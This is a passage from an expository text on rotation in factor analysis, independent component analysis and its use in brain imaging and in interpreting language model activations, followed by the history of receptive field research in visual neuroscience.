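and f₁² + f₂² is the squared distance from the centre. The pupils form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction. Even with infinitely many pupils, the distribution of marks would be identical under every rotation. The same is true of factors with any other distribution if the analyst looks only at means and correlations, as Spearman and Thurstone did.

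Anderson and Rubin thought that the zero loadings in a simple structure might have intrinsic meaning, whereas they called several other ways of fixing the axes more or less arbitrary. Their main reason was that psychologists can design tests to depend on different factors. When they do, the zeros are an assumption that the psychologist brings to the data.

That assumption can be enough. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems*, study oblique rotations that minimise the sum of the absolute loadings, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1, the sum for the point on the circle is 1 when the point lies on an axis and 1.41 when it lies halfway between two axes, so minimising the sum also favours sparsity. They give conditions under which the rotated loadings converge to the true ones as the sample grows.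 The true loadings must be sparse and the number of factors known, but the factors may be Gaussian.

### Finding the axes from the scores

Another answer uses the distribution of the factors across people, which correlations don't capture. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell, working on the motion of gas molecules, derived the theorem that the joint distribution of independent random variables looks the same after every rotation only if they are Gaussian. The round cloud is therefore a special case. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the cloud has some other shape, which contains information about the axes.

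Rohe and Zeng show when varimax can recover that information. Their condition concerns kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. A sparse variable can have a higher kurtosis. For example, if a component equals 1 or −1 on a tenth of occasions, with both signs equally likely, and is 0 otherwise, its average square and average fourth power are both 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² = 10. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, as long as it is not always zero and its fourth moment is finite.

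To see the connection with varimax, take two independent factors with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ. An axis at an angle θ to the first factor measures cf₁ + sf₂, where c = cos θ and s = sin θ. The average fourth power of this mixture is

κc⁴ + 6c²s² + κs⁴ = κ − 2(κ − 3)c²s²

because all the terms with odd powers average to zero. If κ is 10, the value is 10 on a true axis and 6.5 halfway between the two, so maximising fourth powers finds the true axes. If κ is 3, the value is 3 at every angle, which is Anderson and Rubin's objection again. If κ is less than 3, the maximum lies at 45 degrees and varimax picks the worst possible axes.

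Rohe and Zeng's main theorem extends this from two ideal factors to a large, noisy table. They assume that the expected value of the table is ZBYᵀ, where Z holds the scores of the rows, Y describes the columns, and B is a small table linking the two. The rows of Z must be independent draws from one distribution, and within a row the factors must be independent with kurtosis above 3. The tails must not be too heavy, nor the table too sparse. Principal component analysis of the expected table, once centred, yields the factors turned by an unknown rotation, and varimax undoes that rotation. As the numbers of rows and columns grow together, the largest error in any row's estimated scores tends to zero, apart from the order and signs of the factors. Under these conditions, rotation estimates the factors that generated the data, whereas textbooks had presented it mainly as an aid to interpretation.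 Independent component analysis, the subject of the next section, relies on non-Gaussian distributions in the same way.

Thurstone had already looked for a sign of this structure in plots of one factor against another. He wanted to see what he called radial streaks, lines of points running outwards from the centre. Sparse factors produce these streaks because most points that are far from zero on one factor are near zero on the other. He wrote that a plot in which the points evenly filled a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

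### Citations between 22,688 journals

Rohe and Zeng applied the method to a table of citations among 22,688 academic journals, in which each row and each column stands for a journal. A cell is 1 if, in a 5% sample of citations, the row journal cited the column journal more than five times, and 0 otherwise. About one cell in a thousand is 1. They adjusted the table for the large differences in how many citations journals give and receive, extracted principal components, and rotated them with varimax.

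With ten factors, the journals divided into broad fields such as medicine, molecular biology, mathematics, economics and dentistry. The field names came from words in the journals' titles, which the decomposition had not used, so their agreement with the citations is good evidence that the axes correspond to something outside the table. With 100 factors, the fields were narrower, and the plots still had streaks that varimax lined up with the axes.

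The factors also depended on how many were extracted. With ten factors, the *Annals of Statistics* loaded most on computing and economics, while the *Annals of Probability* loaded most on mathematics. With 50, both belonged to a single factor for probability and statistics, and with 100 that factor split in two. These are all reasonable ways to group the journals, so there was no single correct number of factors. Academic publishing is also a favourable case, because most journals belong to few fields, which makes the factors sparse. Abilities that vary smoothly across pupils may be much closer to Gaussian.

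### When varimax fails

Varimax can also perform poorly when the factors are only close to Gaussian. In the discussion printed with Rohe and Zeng's paper, the mathematician Marianna Pensky reports simulations with two factors and no noise. When the kurtosis was 9, the typical error in a row's scores fell from 0.17 of a standard deviation with 100 rows to 0.08 with 500. When it was 3.25, close to the Gaussian value of 3, the error fell only from 0.34 to 0.30, and the corresponding error for the columns rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Choosing axes at random in the correct plane would give an average error of about 0.39, so varimax did little better than guessing in this case.

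Dependence between factors is harder to assess. Rohe and Zeng's proof requires independence, but they regard it as sufficient, not necessary, and they find that varimax works well in practice with correlated factors. Principal component analysis makes the scores uncorrelated, and the streaks usually remain, though not always at exact right angles. In 40 or 50 studies, Kaiser had compared a procedure very similar to varimax with a more elaborate one designed for correlated factors, and the two versions of a factor correlated at 0.99 on average. This agreement doesn't show that either procedure found the true factors. If two causes nearly always act together, most of the distant points lie between their axes, and varimax is likely to put one axis along the combination and another along the difference.

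Rotation can also make noise look like a component. Dziuban and Shirkey, in *Principal Components, Random Numbers, and Transformations*, discuss a 1970 case in which Shaycoft added four columns of random numbers to ten real variables. After a varimax rotation, an analyst who did not know the columns were random would have had to interpret them as a meaningful component.

Cattell tested oblique simple structure by comparing rotated loadings from data with a known physical structure, the "ball problem", with those from two tables of random data with the same basic parameters. The structured data gave significantly more loadings near zero, and searches from different starting positions returned to the same axes more exactly. Rotation produced factors in both cases, so the evidence for structure was the number of near-zero loadings and how reliably the searches found the same axes.

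### Scores that the loadings leave open

Even when the loadings are known exactly, the factor model does not determine each person's scores. With p tests and m common factors, every person has p marks but m + p unknowns, the common factors and one specific part for each test. Louis Guttman showed in 1955 how serious this can be. Let R² be the proportion of a factor's variance that the best weighted total of the marks can predict. One can complete the scores by adding to this prediction any variable that has variance 1 − R² and no correlation with the tests. Subtracting the same variable works equally well. The two sets of scores both satisfy the model perfectly, and their correlation is

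R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

The four dice tests in the previous section had loadings of 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 on a single factor. Their R² is 0.46, so two valid sets of scores can correlate as low as −0.08. Someone near the top on one set could be near the bottom on the other. With ten tests that each load 0.7 on the factor, R² rises to 0.91 and the lowest possible correlation is 0.81. Many good tests therefore reduce the problem, which is why Rohe and Zeng can recover scores from tables with a growing number of columns. But a psychologist with a handful of tests may know the loadings well and still know little about where a particular pupil stands on the factor. Principal component scores don't have this ambiguity because they are weighted totals of the marks, with no separate specific parts.

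### Rotating towards a theory

Varimax and simple structure are general criteria, applied in the same way to every data set. An analyst with a theory can instead write down the loadings it predicts and rotate the factors to match them as closely as possible. This is called target rotation, or Procrustes rotation, after the innkeeper in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed. If A is the original table of loadings and H is the target, the method finds the rotation T that minimises the sum of squared differences between the entries of AT and H.

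Every rotation fits the data equally well, so a close match to a target can be weak evidence for it. The four language and mathematics tests all load 0.89 on a general factor when that is the target, and each loads 0.95 on its own skill when the target is two separate skills. Either result could be mistaken for confirmation. The number of angles to adjust grows quickly with the number of factors, reaching 105 with 15 factors.

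The best-known dispute about this concerned the psychologist J. P. Guilford. His model, described in *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* (1966), classifies abilities by five operations, six products and four kinds of content. This gives 120 possible abilities, such as memory for relations between symbols. Much of the evidence for them came from rotations towards the loadings that Guilford expected. In *On the Subjective Character of the Empirical Base of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model* (1973), Horn and Knapp assigned tests to factors at random to create rival theories, then rotated Guilford's data towards those. The results supported the random theories about as well as Guilford's own. His rotations were therefore not strong evidence for the model, although this did not show that the model was wrong.

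A theory can be tested more strictly if it specifies more zeros than are needed to fix the axes. Anderson and Rubin point out that the extra zeros can restrict the correlations the model can produce, so the data can contradict it. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) reports such a test on seven of Guilford's data sets. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. When the factors could correlate, Guilford's classification fitted better than the one alternative considered. This is some support for his grouping of the tests, but it is evidence against treating the groups as separate, uncorrelated abilities.

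## Independent component analysis, from mixed voices to language models

Suppose two people speak at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the separate voices from the recordings alone. Thurstone chose his axes by assuming that most loadings are zero. ICA allows any loadings but assumes that the scores, here the voices, are statistically independent, so the value of one voice at any instant gives no information about the value of the other.

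### Comon's theorem

Call the voices at one instant s₁ and s₂ and the recordings x₁ and x₂. Then

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

or x = As for short. This is the linear component model again. The entries of s are the components, which ICA researchers call sources, and each column of A holds the loadings of one source.

Anyone who knew A could solve the two equations for the voices, but in ICA both A and s are unknown. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) explain in *Independent component analysis* that the recordings cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its loadings leaves the recordings unchanged, as does reversing the signs of both or listing the sources and their loadings in a different order.

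*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) based the method on three conditions that make the sources identifiable. The sources must be independent, at most one may be Gaussian, and the mixing matrix A must be invertible. Under these conditions, if an analyst finds weighted sums of the recordings that are independent of one another, those sums are the original sources, though their order, sign and scale may differ.

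Comon derived this from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, as Theis (2004) notes in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*. According to that theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that enters both sums must be Gaussian. A non-Gaussian voice therefore cannot contribute to two independent estimates. A single Gaussian source cannot contribute to both either, because it would make them correlated. Two Gaussian sources can mix with each other and still produce independent estimates, because of the symmetry in Maxwell's theorem.

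Independence is a stronger condition than the zero correlation that principal component analysis (PCA) provides. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of numbers that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. The two numbers are uncorrelated, but if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

### FastICA on four instants

A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, which is the idea behind the central limit theorem. An analyst can therefore look for sources by finding the weighted sums of the recordings that are least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja's FastICA algorithm does this in three stages.

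Suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Mixing them with loadings from Hyvärinen and Oja's paper gives x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. The algorithm receives only the values of x₁ and x₂.

| Instant | s₁ | s₂ | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.28 | 1.39 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.28 | −1.39 |
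| 4 | −1 | −1 | −5 | −3 | −1.39 | −0.28 |

1. Centre the recordings by subtracting their means. Here the means are already zero.
2. Whiten them, which means replacing them with uncorrelated variables of variance 1. The recordings have variances 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. Dividing x₁ by √13 gives z₁. Subtracting 7/13 of x₁ from x₂ removes the correlation, and rescaling the remainder gives z₂ = (13x₂ − 7x₁)/(4√13). Analysts usually whiten with PCA, which gives the same result up to a rotation.
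3. Rotate the axes until the projections onto them are as far from Gaussian as possible.

Before whitening, A has four unknown entries. Afterwards, the four points form a tilted square, and only the angle of the tilt is unknown, as with any whitened mixture of two sources. With n recordings, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, which is about half when n is large.

Kurtosis can determine the angle. Projecting the whitened points onto any axis gives a mixture as₁ + bs₂ with a² + b² = 1, whose kurtosis is 1 + 4a²b². This equals 1 when the axis matches a source and rises to 2 halfway between the sources. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, so the sources are the least Gaussian projections. Varimax would select the halfway mixtures because it maximizes kurtosis, but FastICA can find the sources because it measures departure from 3 in either direction.

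The algorithm does not try every angle. Starting from a direction w, it computes

new w = average of z(w·z)³ − 3w

and rescales the result to length 1. For these sources, one step turns the mixture weights a and b into −2a³ and −2b³ before rescaling, so the ratio between them is cubed. If the search starts at z₁, the ratio of s₁ to s₂ is 2/3. It falls to 0.30 after one step, 0.026 after two and 0.00002 after three, at which point the projection is s₂ with an arbitrary sign. The perpendicular axis gives s₁. In terms of the recordings, s₁ = (3x₂ − x₁)/4 and s₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2, and both equal 1 at the first instant, as they should.

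Kurtosis estimated from a finite sample is sensitive to outliers. Adding one value ten standard deviations from the mean to a Gaussian sample of 1,000 values raises its kurtosis from 3 to nearly 11. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend replacing the fourth power in kurtosis with a function that grows more slowly, such as the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine.

### Edges, blinks and brain networks

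Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied ICA to photographs of natural scenes in 1997. Each row of their table was a small patch of a photograph and each column a pixel, so ICA described every patch as a sum of basic patterns with independent strengths. Most of the filters that measure those strengths were edge detectors, each confined to one part of the patch and tuned to one orientation. They resemble the receptive fields of many cells in the visual cortex. PCA, by contrast, yields patterns that spread over the whole patch. An edge at a particular place and angle is rare but strong when it occurs, so its strength has a high kurtosis. Edges are not fully independent, though, because a long contour activates several neighbouring filters at once. Olshausen and Field had obtained similar filters a year earlier by looking for sparse strengths, so the result does not establish that independence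 explains the filters.

Removing eye blinks from brain recordings is closer to the problem of the two voices. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record small voltages, and a blink produces a much larger voltage that reaches many electrodes at once. Researchers identify the blink source by its time course and its distribution over the scalp, multiply it by its loadings, and subtract the result from the recordings. If s₂ in the table above were a blink, its contribution at the first instant would be (3, 1), and subtracting it would leave (2, 2) from the brain.

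Hyvärinen and Oja describe a test of this by Ricardo Vigário and colleagues, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The researchers deliberately created disturbances by asking a volunteer in a 122-sensor helmet to blink, move his eyes from side to side and clench his teeth for up to 20 seconds, and by placing a digital watch a metre away. FastICA found separate sources for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and two sets of jaw muscles. After the researchers filtered out slow changes, it also found a source for the watch. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew several of the causes beforehand. The causes were also physically separate, so independence was a reasonable assumption.

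Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes called voxels. Blood oxygen follows neural activity with a delay. Researchers usually apply ICA across space. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* describes this setup, in which each row of the table is a moment and each column is a voxel. Each source is a map of the brain, and its loadings give the map's strength over time. Independence here means that a voxel's value on one map gives no information about its value on another. The method needs no timetable of tasks, so researchers use it to find networks of regions whose activity rises and falls together in people at rest.

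### The dispute over fMRI

These brain maps need not be independent. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, succeed on fMRI because brain maps are sparse. Infomax, which Bell and Sejnowski introduced in 1995, adjusts a small neural network to maximise the information in its outputs. The standard form of Infomax suits heavy-tailed sources.

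Daubechies and colleagues drew their main evidence from artificial maps of 100 by 100 pixels. Each map had a rectangular active region, with values around 2, on a background with values around −1. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the picture, so the maps were independent if the rectangles overlapped on 3% of it (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03). The researchers mixed the two maps and used the algorithms to try to separate them. In one version with independent maps, both algorithms failed. When the researchers moved one rectangle so that the two no longer overlapped, the maps became dependent, but both algorithms succeeded. With smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the picture, the algorithms succeeded whatever the overlap.

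They then ran a similar experiment on three people, who watched two flickering wedges on a disc. Each wedge spanned 120 degrees. Overlapping them by 40 degrees makes them independent within the disc, because each wedge then covers a third of the other, just as it covers a third of the disc. The researchers compared the maps from ICA with maps from earlier scans in which each wedge appeared alone. The independent arrangement gave no noticeable advantage. But in most conditions, ICA did better when the analysis included the whole brain rather than just the areas that responded to the disc. Including more of the brain destroys the independence but makes the active regions a smaller share of the total, so Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity mattered most.

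In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied that a source is the whole map, including the background. When the rectangles are medium or large, the values in a map form two humps and their kurtosis is close to 3, so algorithms that look for a single peak with heavy tails would be expected to fail. To test this, they generated independent sources with the same distributions and mixed them at random. They also added a version of Infomax for light-tailed sources, and ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that handles both light-tailed and heavy-tailed sources. The table gives each algorithm's average error, where 0 means perfect separation, 1 means each estimate is an equal mixture of both sources, and anything below 0.1 counts as good.

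| Active region | Kurtosis of the sources | FastICA | Infomax, heavy-tailed | Infomax, light-tailed | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.88 and 3.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 3.26 and 3.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 3.00 and 3.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 8.64 and 8.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

ICA-EBM separated the sources in every case, even when they included regions that covered about half the picture and were not sparse in any ordinary sense. Independence is therefore enough to separate the sources if the algorithm suits them. Calhoun and colleagues also emphasised the bottom row, where the standard algorithms did best even though the active region was largest.

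That last result is weaker evidence against sparsity than it seems. The stated distributions imply that the kurtosis peaks when the active region fills about 95% of the picture, leaving only a small patch of background. ICA first subtracts the mean, which puts most pixels near zero and a few far from it. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

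They found a clearer mistake in another of Daubechies's examples, which seemed to show ICA separating sparse Gaussian sources. Comon's theorem does not allow this. Each source actually switched at random between a wide and a narrow Gaussian distribution. Such a mixture is not Gaussian, and its kurtosis was above 6.

The square of whitened points from the FastICA example shows that the most independent axes can differ from the sparsest ones. On the source axes, both values are always 1 or −1, and they are independent. On axes turned by 45 degrees, exactly one value is non-zero at any instant, so the components are sparser but dependent. An algorithm that maximises independence returns the source axes, while one that favours heavy tails returns the turned axes. This is probably why heavy-tailed Infomax scored 0.92 on the large regions, close to an equal mixture.

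Both sides were partly right. The standard algorithms are biased toward heavy-tailed sources and, as Daubechies and colleagues observed, miss independent sources with differently shaped distributions. Calhoun and colleagues showed that this is a limitation of those algorithms, not of independence as a principle. But they tested only independent artificial sources, so their reply did not explain the wedge result. Enlarging the region in that experiment made the maps sparser and probably also more heavy-tailed, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

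Independent component analysis can still work when the sources are somewhat dependent. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies sources that are only pairwise mean independent, which means that knowing one source does not change the average of another, though it may change its spread. The axes can still be identified if the distribution is sufficiently general, but being non-Gaussian is no longer enough. For example, the tilted square is non-Gaussian, but its axes cannot be identified because both of its descriptions satisfy pairwise mean independence.

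### Finding components that come back

FastICA and Infomax start from random weights, and as *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* warns, they can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Two runs on the same scans may then give different maps. Johan Himberg, Aapo Hyvärinen and Fabrizio Esposito introduced a check called ICASSO in 2004:

1. Run ICA many times from different starting weights, on resampled versions of the data, or both.
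2. Pool the estimated components from all the runs and calculate the correlation between every pair, ignoring signs.
3. Group similar estimates into clusters.
4. Score each cluster by the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to estimates outside it. A score near 1 means that almost the same component came back in every run.
5. Keep the most central member of each reliable cluster.

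*Electroconvulsive Therapy Response in Major Depressive Disorder* ran Infomax 20 times with 75 components, producing 1,500 estimates to cluster. Three raters then inspected the resulting maps to select components for further analysis. Clustering could not make this selection, because a component caused by a heartbeat or head movement can be as reliable as one that reflects a brain network.

A component can also be wrong even if it appears in every run. In Calhoun's table, the error of 0.92 for heavy-tailed Infomax on large regions varied by only about 0.0005 across repetitions. The algorithm found nearly the same wrong axes each time, and ICASSO would have given them a high score. Restarting an algorithm shows whether its answer depends on the starting point, and resampling shows whether it depends on the particular observations. Researchers need another algorithm with a different assumption,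 or a known cause such as the digital watch, to test the algorithm's own assumption.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

Comon's theorem applies to sources that add together. If the recordings are some unknown nonlinear function of the sources, independence alone no longer determines the sources. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved this in 1999 with a construction that works on almost any pair of continuous recordings. Let y₁ be the proportion of instants at which the first recording is below its present value. Let y₂ be the same proportion for the second recording, counting only instants at which the first recording has its present value. Then y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever y₁ is, so the two are independent. But y₁ depends only on the first recording, which contains both voices, so the construction has not separated them.

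The same difficulty affected machine learning research on disentangled representations. This work aimed to train a network on unlabelled images so that each of its internal variables followed one property of the scene, such as an object's colour, size or position. Most methods favoured variables that were independent. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that independence is not enough without further assumptions about the network or the data. The reason is again the rotation problem. One can stretch each independent variable separately until it is Gaussian, rotate all the variables together, and undo the stretching. The joint distribution is unchanged, but each new variable depends on all the old ones. A network adjusted for the change produces the same images, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which set of variables is right.

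Under the theorem, a network's design or training could still happen to favour useful variables. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six leading methods on seven sets of images whose true properties were known. The random seed and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without the true labels, and recommended that researchers state what supervision or built-in assumptions their methods rely on.

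Changes in loudness over time can reveal Gaussian sources that ordinary ICA cannot separate. Suppose two such sources both have variance 1 in the first minute, so the whitened recordings form a round cloud with no preferred axes. In the second minute, the first source has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. The same whitening now produces an ellipse whose long axis points along the first source. Neither minute is enough alone, because whitening the second minute separately would make its cloud round too.

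Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka extended this idea to nonlinear mixing in 2016. Their method divides a recording into segments and trains a network to identify each observation's segment. If the sources' variances change in sufficiently different ways between segments, the network can do this well only by computing how active each source is. Its last hidden layer then contains linear mixtures of a fixed function of each source, such as its square, which ordinary ICA can separate. Later work by Hyvärinen, Ilyes Khemakhem and others allowed any observed variable in place of the segment number, such as a class label or a simultaneous measurement. The sources must be independent once that variable is known, and the variable must affect them in enough different ways. For n sources whose variances change, this requires at least n + 1 segments. Even then, the method may recover each source in a stretched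 or compressed form, so its scale is less certain than in the linear case.

### One million activations per layer

A language model transforms text nonlinearly, so ICA of its activations is not guaranteed to recover whatever caused the text. But researchers can still use linear ICA to look for directions within a single layer, if that layer's activations are approximately a sum of them. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied linear ICA to three small open models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base).

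They wanted a first step that needed fewer computing resources than training sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rebuild activations from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of such autoencoders, took more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations.

For each layer, Liu and Han collected one million activation vectors from the residual stream, each at a randomly chosen token in a body of mixed text. Ordinary FastICA coped badly with them. Some tokens have far longer activation vectors than others and can dominate the fit. A few components also kept moving long after the rest had settled, and the usual stopping rule rejects a layer if even one component has not converged. Liu and Han made three changes:

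- They rescaled every activation vector to length 1 before centring and whitening.
- When the strict rule failed, they accepted a layer if about 95% of its components had settled, and marked the others as unstable.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

The first two changes together raised the number of accepted layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10 of 12. Rescaling alone raised it to 8, and the looser rule alone to 6. Total iterations also fell by 21.5%. But acceptance shows only that the calculation settled. Nine layers passed the strict test even with just 1,000 vectors, hardly more than the 768 dimensions of each. Acceptance is also a weaker check than ICASSO, since a component can settle in one run and be missing from the next.

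Projections onto random directions in these layers were nearly Gaussian. Projections onto ICA components were much less Gaussian, as expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The directions in public sparse autoencoders were also clearly non-Gaussian, which is more informative because the autoencoders were not trained to find such directions. Both methods seem to respond to the same property of the activations.

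To see whether people could name the components, the researchers sampled 50 from each model. They labeled 142 of the 150, 127 of them with high confidence. For each of these 127, a second expert wrote some prompts that should activate the component and some that should not, then judged 121 labels fully supported and six partly supported. One component in GPT-2 Small scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but only 0.16 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. This kind of contrast is much better evidence for a label than a list of strongly activating examples. However, the audit was not blind, because the second expert knew the proposed labels when writing the prompts.

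Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text a component needs. They fed the model increasingly long excerpts ending at the same token until the component reappeared. Early layers contain mostly components that respond to the token itself or a short phrase, while later layers have more that depend on wider context. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A search based on kurtosis may therefore favour components that are easy to name because they respond to a single word, and be less suited to finding broader ones.

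Some components follow a topic over several words. In a sentence about a trip to the bank, one component of GPT-2 Small became active at "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The strongest sparse autoencoder features on that sentence mostly peaked at one token or a short span.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han used two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The first measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a property, such as a news article's topic, from only a few components. ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders on all three models and consistently better than PCA. This supports using non-Gaussian shape, rather than variance, to identify which directions matter.

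The second test removes the components most associated with one topic and checks whether this harms the performance of classifiers for that topic more than classifiers for others. ICA did better than the autoencoders when few or a moderate number of components were removed, but the autoencoders matched and sometimes outperformed it as the number grew. Liu and Han warn that this test can be sensitive to its settings. The comparison is also uneven, because removing 100 components takes away a large part of an ICA basis but a tiny part of an autoencoder's dictionary.

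ICA and the autoencoder find partly the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the autoencoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most components had a moderate match. Among the sampled components of GPT-2 Small, the lowest, middle and highest values were 0.10, 0.44 and 0.75. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.15 among 30,000 random directions, so 0.44 is well above chance but 0.10 is not. The component with the lowest match was labeled "Water, Removed", and its nearest autoencoder feature was inactive on the component's strongest example. The autoencoder may have missed such a component, or the component may be a mixture that ICA failed to separate, and the overlap doesn't show which.

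The results also do not show that the components are independent sources. Hyvärinen and Oja note that even when the ICA model is false, the calculation still returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find. Features of text often occur together, as finance and bank deposits do, so strict independence is unlikely. Rescaling the vectors discards their lengths, which may carry information.

The most basic limit of standard ICA is that it can find at most one component per dimension, or 768 in a layer of GPT-2 Small, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary can hold tens of thousands of directions. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, ICA cannot find a separate component for each, however much text the researchers collect.

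## Receptive fields and the search for what one neuron means

Factor analysis, PCA and ICA all search for new axes in a table of data. A neuroscientist who records from one cell at a time skips that step, because the electrode measures a single column of the table. The neuroscientist then has to work out what that column means. From the 1950s onwards, researchers mostly did this by looking for the stimulus that made the cell fire the most spikes, which are brief electrical pulses.

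A cell's receptive field is the part of the stimulus space that changes its firing. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* traces the term to Charles Sherrington, who used it for the area of skin where a stimulus could cause a reflex. Keffer Hartline extended it to the area of the retina where light makes a given cell fire. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler found that receptive fields in the cat's retina have two concentric zones. In some cells, light in the centre raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. In others the effects are reversed.

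### Slits of light in the cat's cortex

Signals from the retina pass through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus to the primary visual cortex, or V1. In his 1981 Nobel lecture, David Hubel recalled that diffuse light had no effect on cells there, whether the cat was awake or asleep. When he and Torsten Wiesel tried Kuffler's round spots in 1958, the cells still did not respond. *The life of the cortical column* reports that after several hours with one cell, Hubel and Wiesel slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot.

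Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded several hundred cells in 24 anaesthetised cats and studied 45 of the cells for two to nine hours each. They shone a small spot of light, often one degree across (twice the width of the full moon), at one position after another and marked on paper whether the cell fired more or less. One cell fired less when the spot fell anywhere in a vertical strip one degree wide and four degrees long, and more when it fell on either side. A spot that covered the whole field had no effect because the two responses cancelled. Another cell, which had an excitatory strip in the middle, fired strongly when a vertical slit of light covered the strip and not at all when the slit was horizontal.

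Their next major paper, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962), sorted 303 cells into two groups. They called 233 of them simple. A map made with small spots of light usually predicts, at least roughly, how a simple cell responds to any other shape, because light adds up within an excitatory or inhibitory region and the two kinds of region oppose each other. Turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from the orientation that worked best usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

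The other 70 cells were complex, and spot maps did not predict their responses. One fired when a vertical edge with its bright side on the left appeared anywhere in a region 16 degrees long. Another responded to a horizontal strip of black tape at any height in its field, but stopped if the tape tilted by more than 10 degrees. Complex cells therefore respond to a particular orientation across a range of positions. The counts are less certain than the distinction between simple and complex cells, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and thought some of them might actually be complex.

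They also proposed how the brain could build such cells in two steps:

1. Several geniculate cells whose excitatory centres lie in a row all excite one cortical cell. A slit along the row covers every centre at once, while a slit across it covers only one or two. The cortical cell is then a simple cell that prefers the direction of the row.
2. Several simple cells with the same preferred orientation, but slightly different positions, all excite another cortical cell. An edge anywhere in the combined area drives at least one of them, so the last cell responds wherever the edge falls. It is a complex cell.

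Hubel and Wiesel inferred this scheme from the receptive fields and from the fact that cells with the same preferred orientation are grouped in columns. They had not traced the connections, and warned that the diagrams "should not be interpreted literally". In 1995 Clay Reid and José-Manuel Alonso found direct support for the first step. They recorded from geniculate and simple cells at the same time, and connected pairs usually had overlapping receptive field regions of the same sign.

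Complex cells also exposed a weakness in the method. Spots did not work on them, so Hubel and Wiesel had to find effective stimuli by trial and error. They noted the risk of over- or underestimating how complex the best stimulus was. For example, an experimenter could not discover that a cell preferred curved lines without trying one.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

By 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow thought such findings were enough for a general theory of perception, which he stated as five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*. The first is that the brain should be understood at the level of interactions between individual cells. The second is that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that experience and development match each cell's preferred stimulus to patterns that recur in the world. The fourth,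 and most contentious, is that a perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth is that a neuron's rapid firing means high certainty that its preferred stimulus is present.

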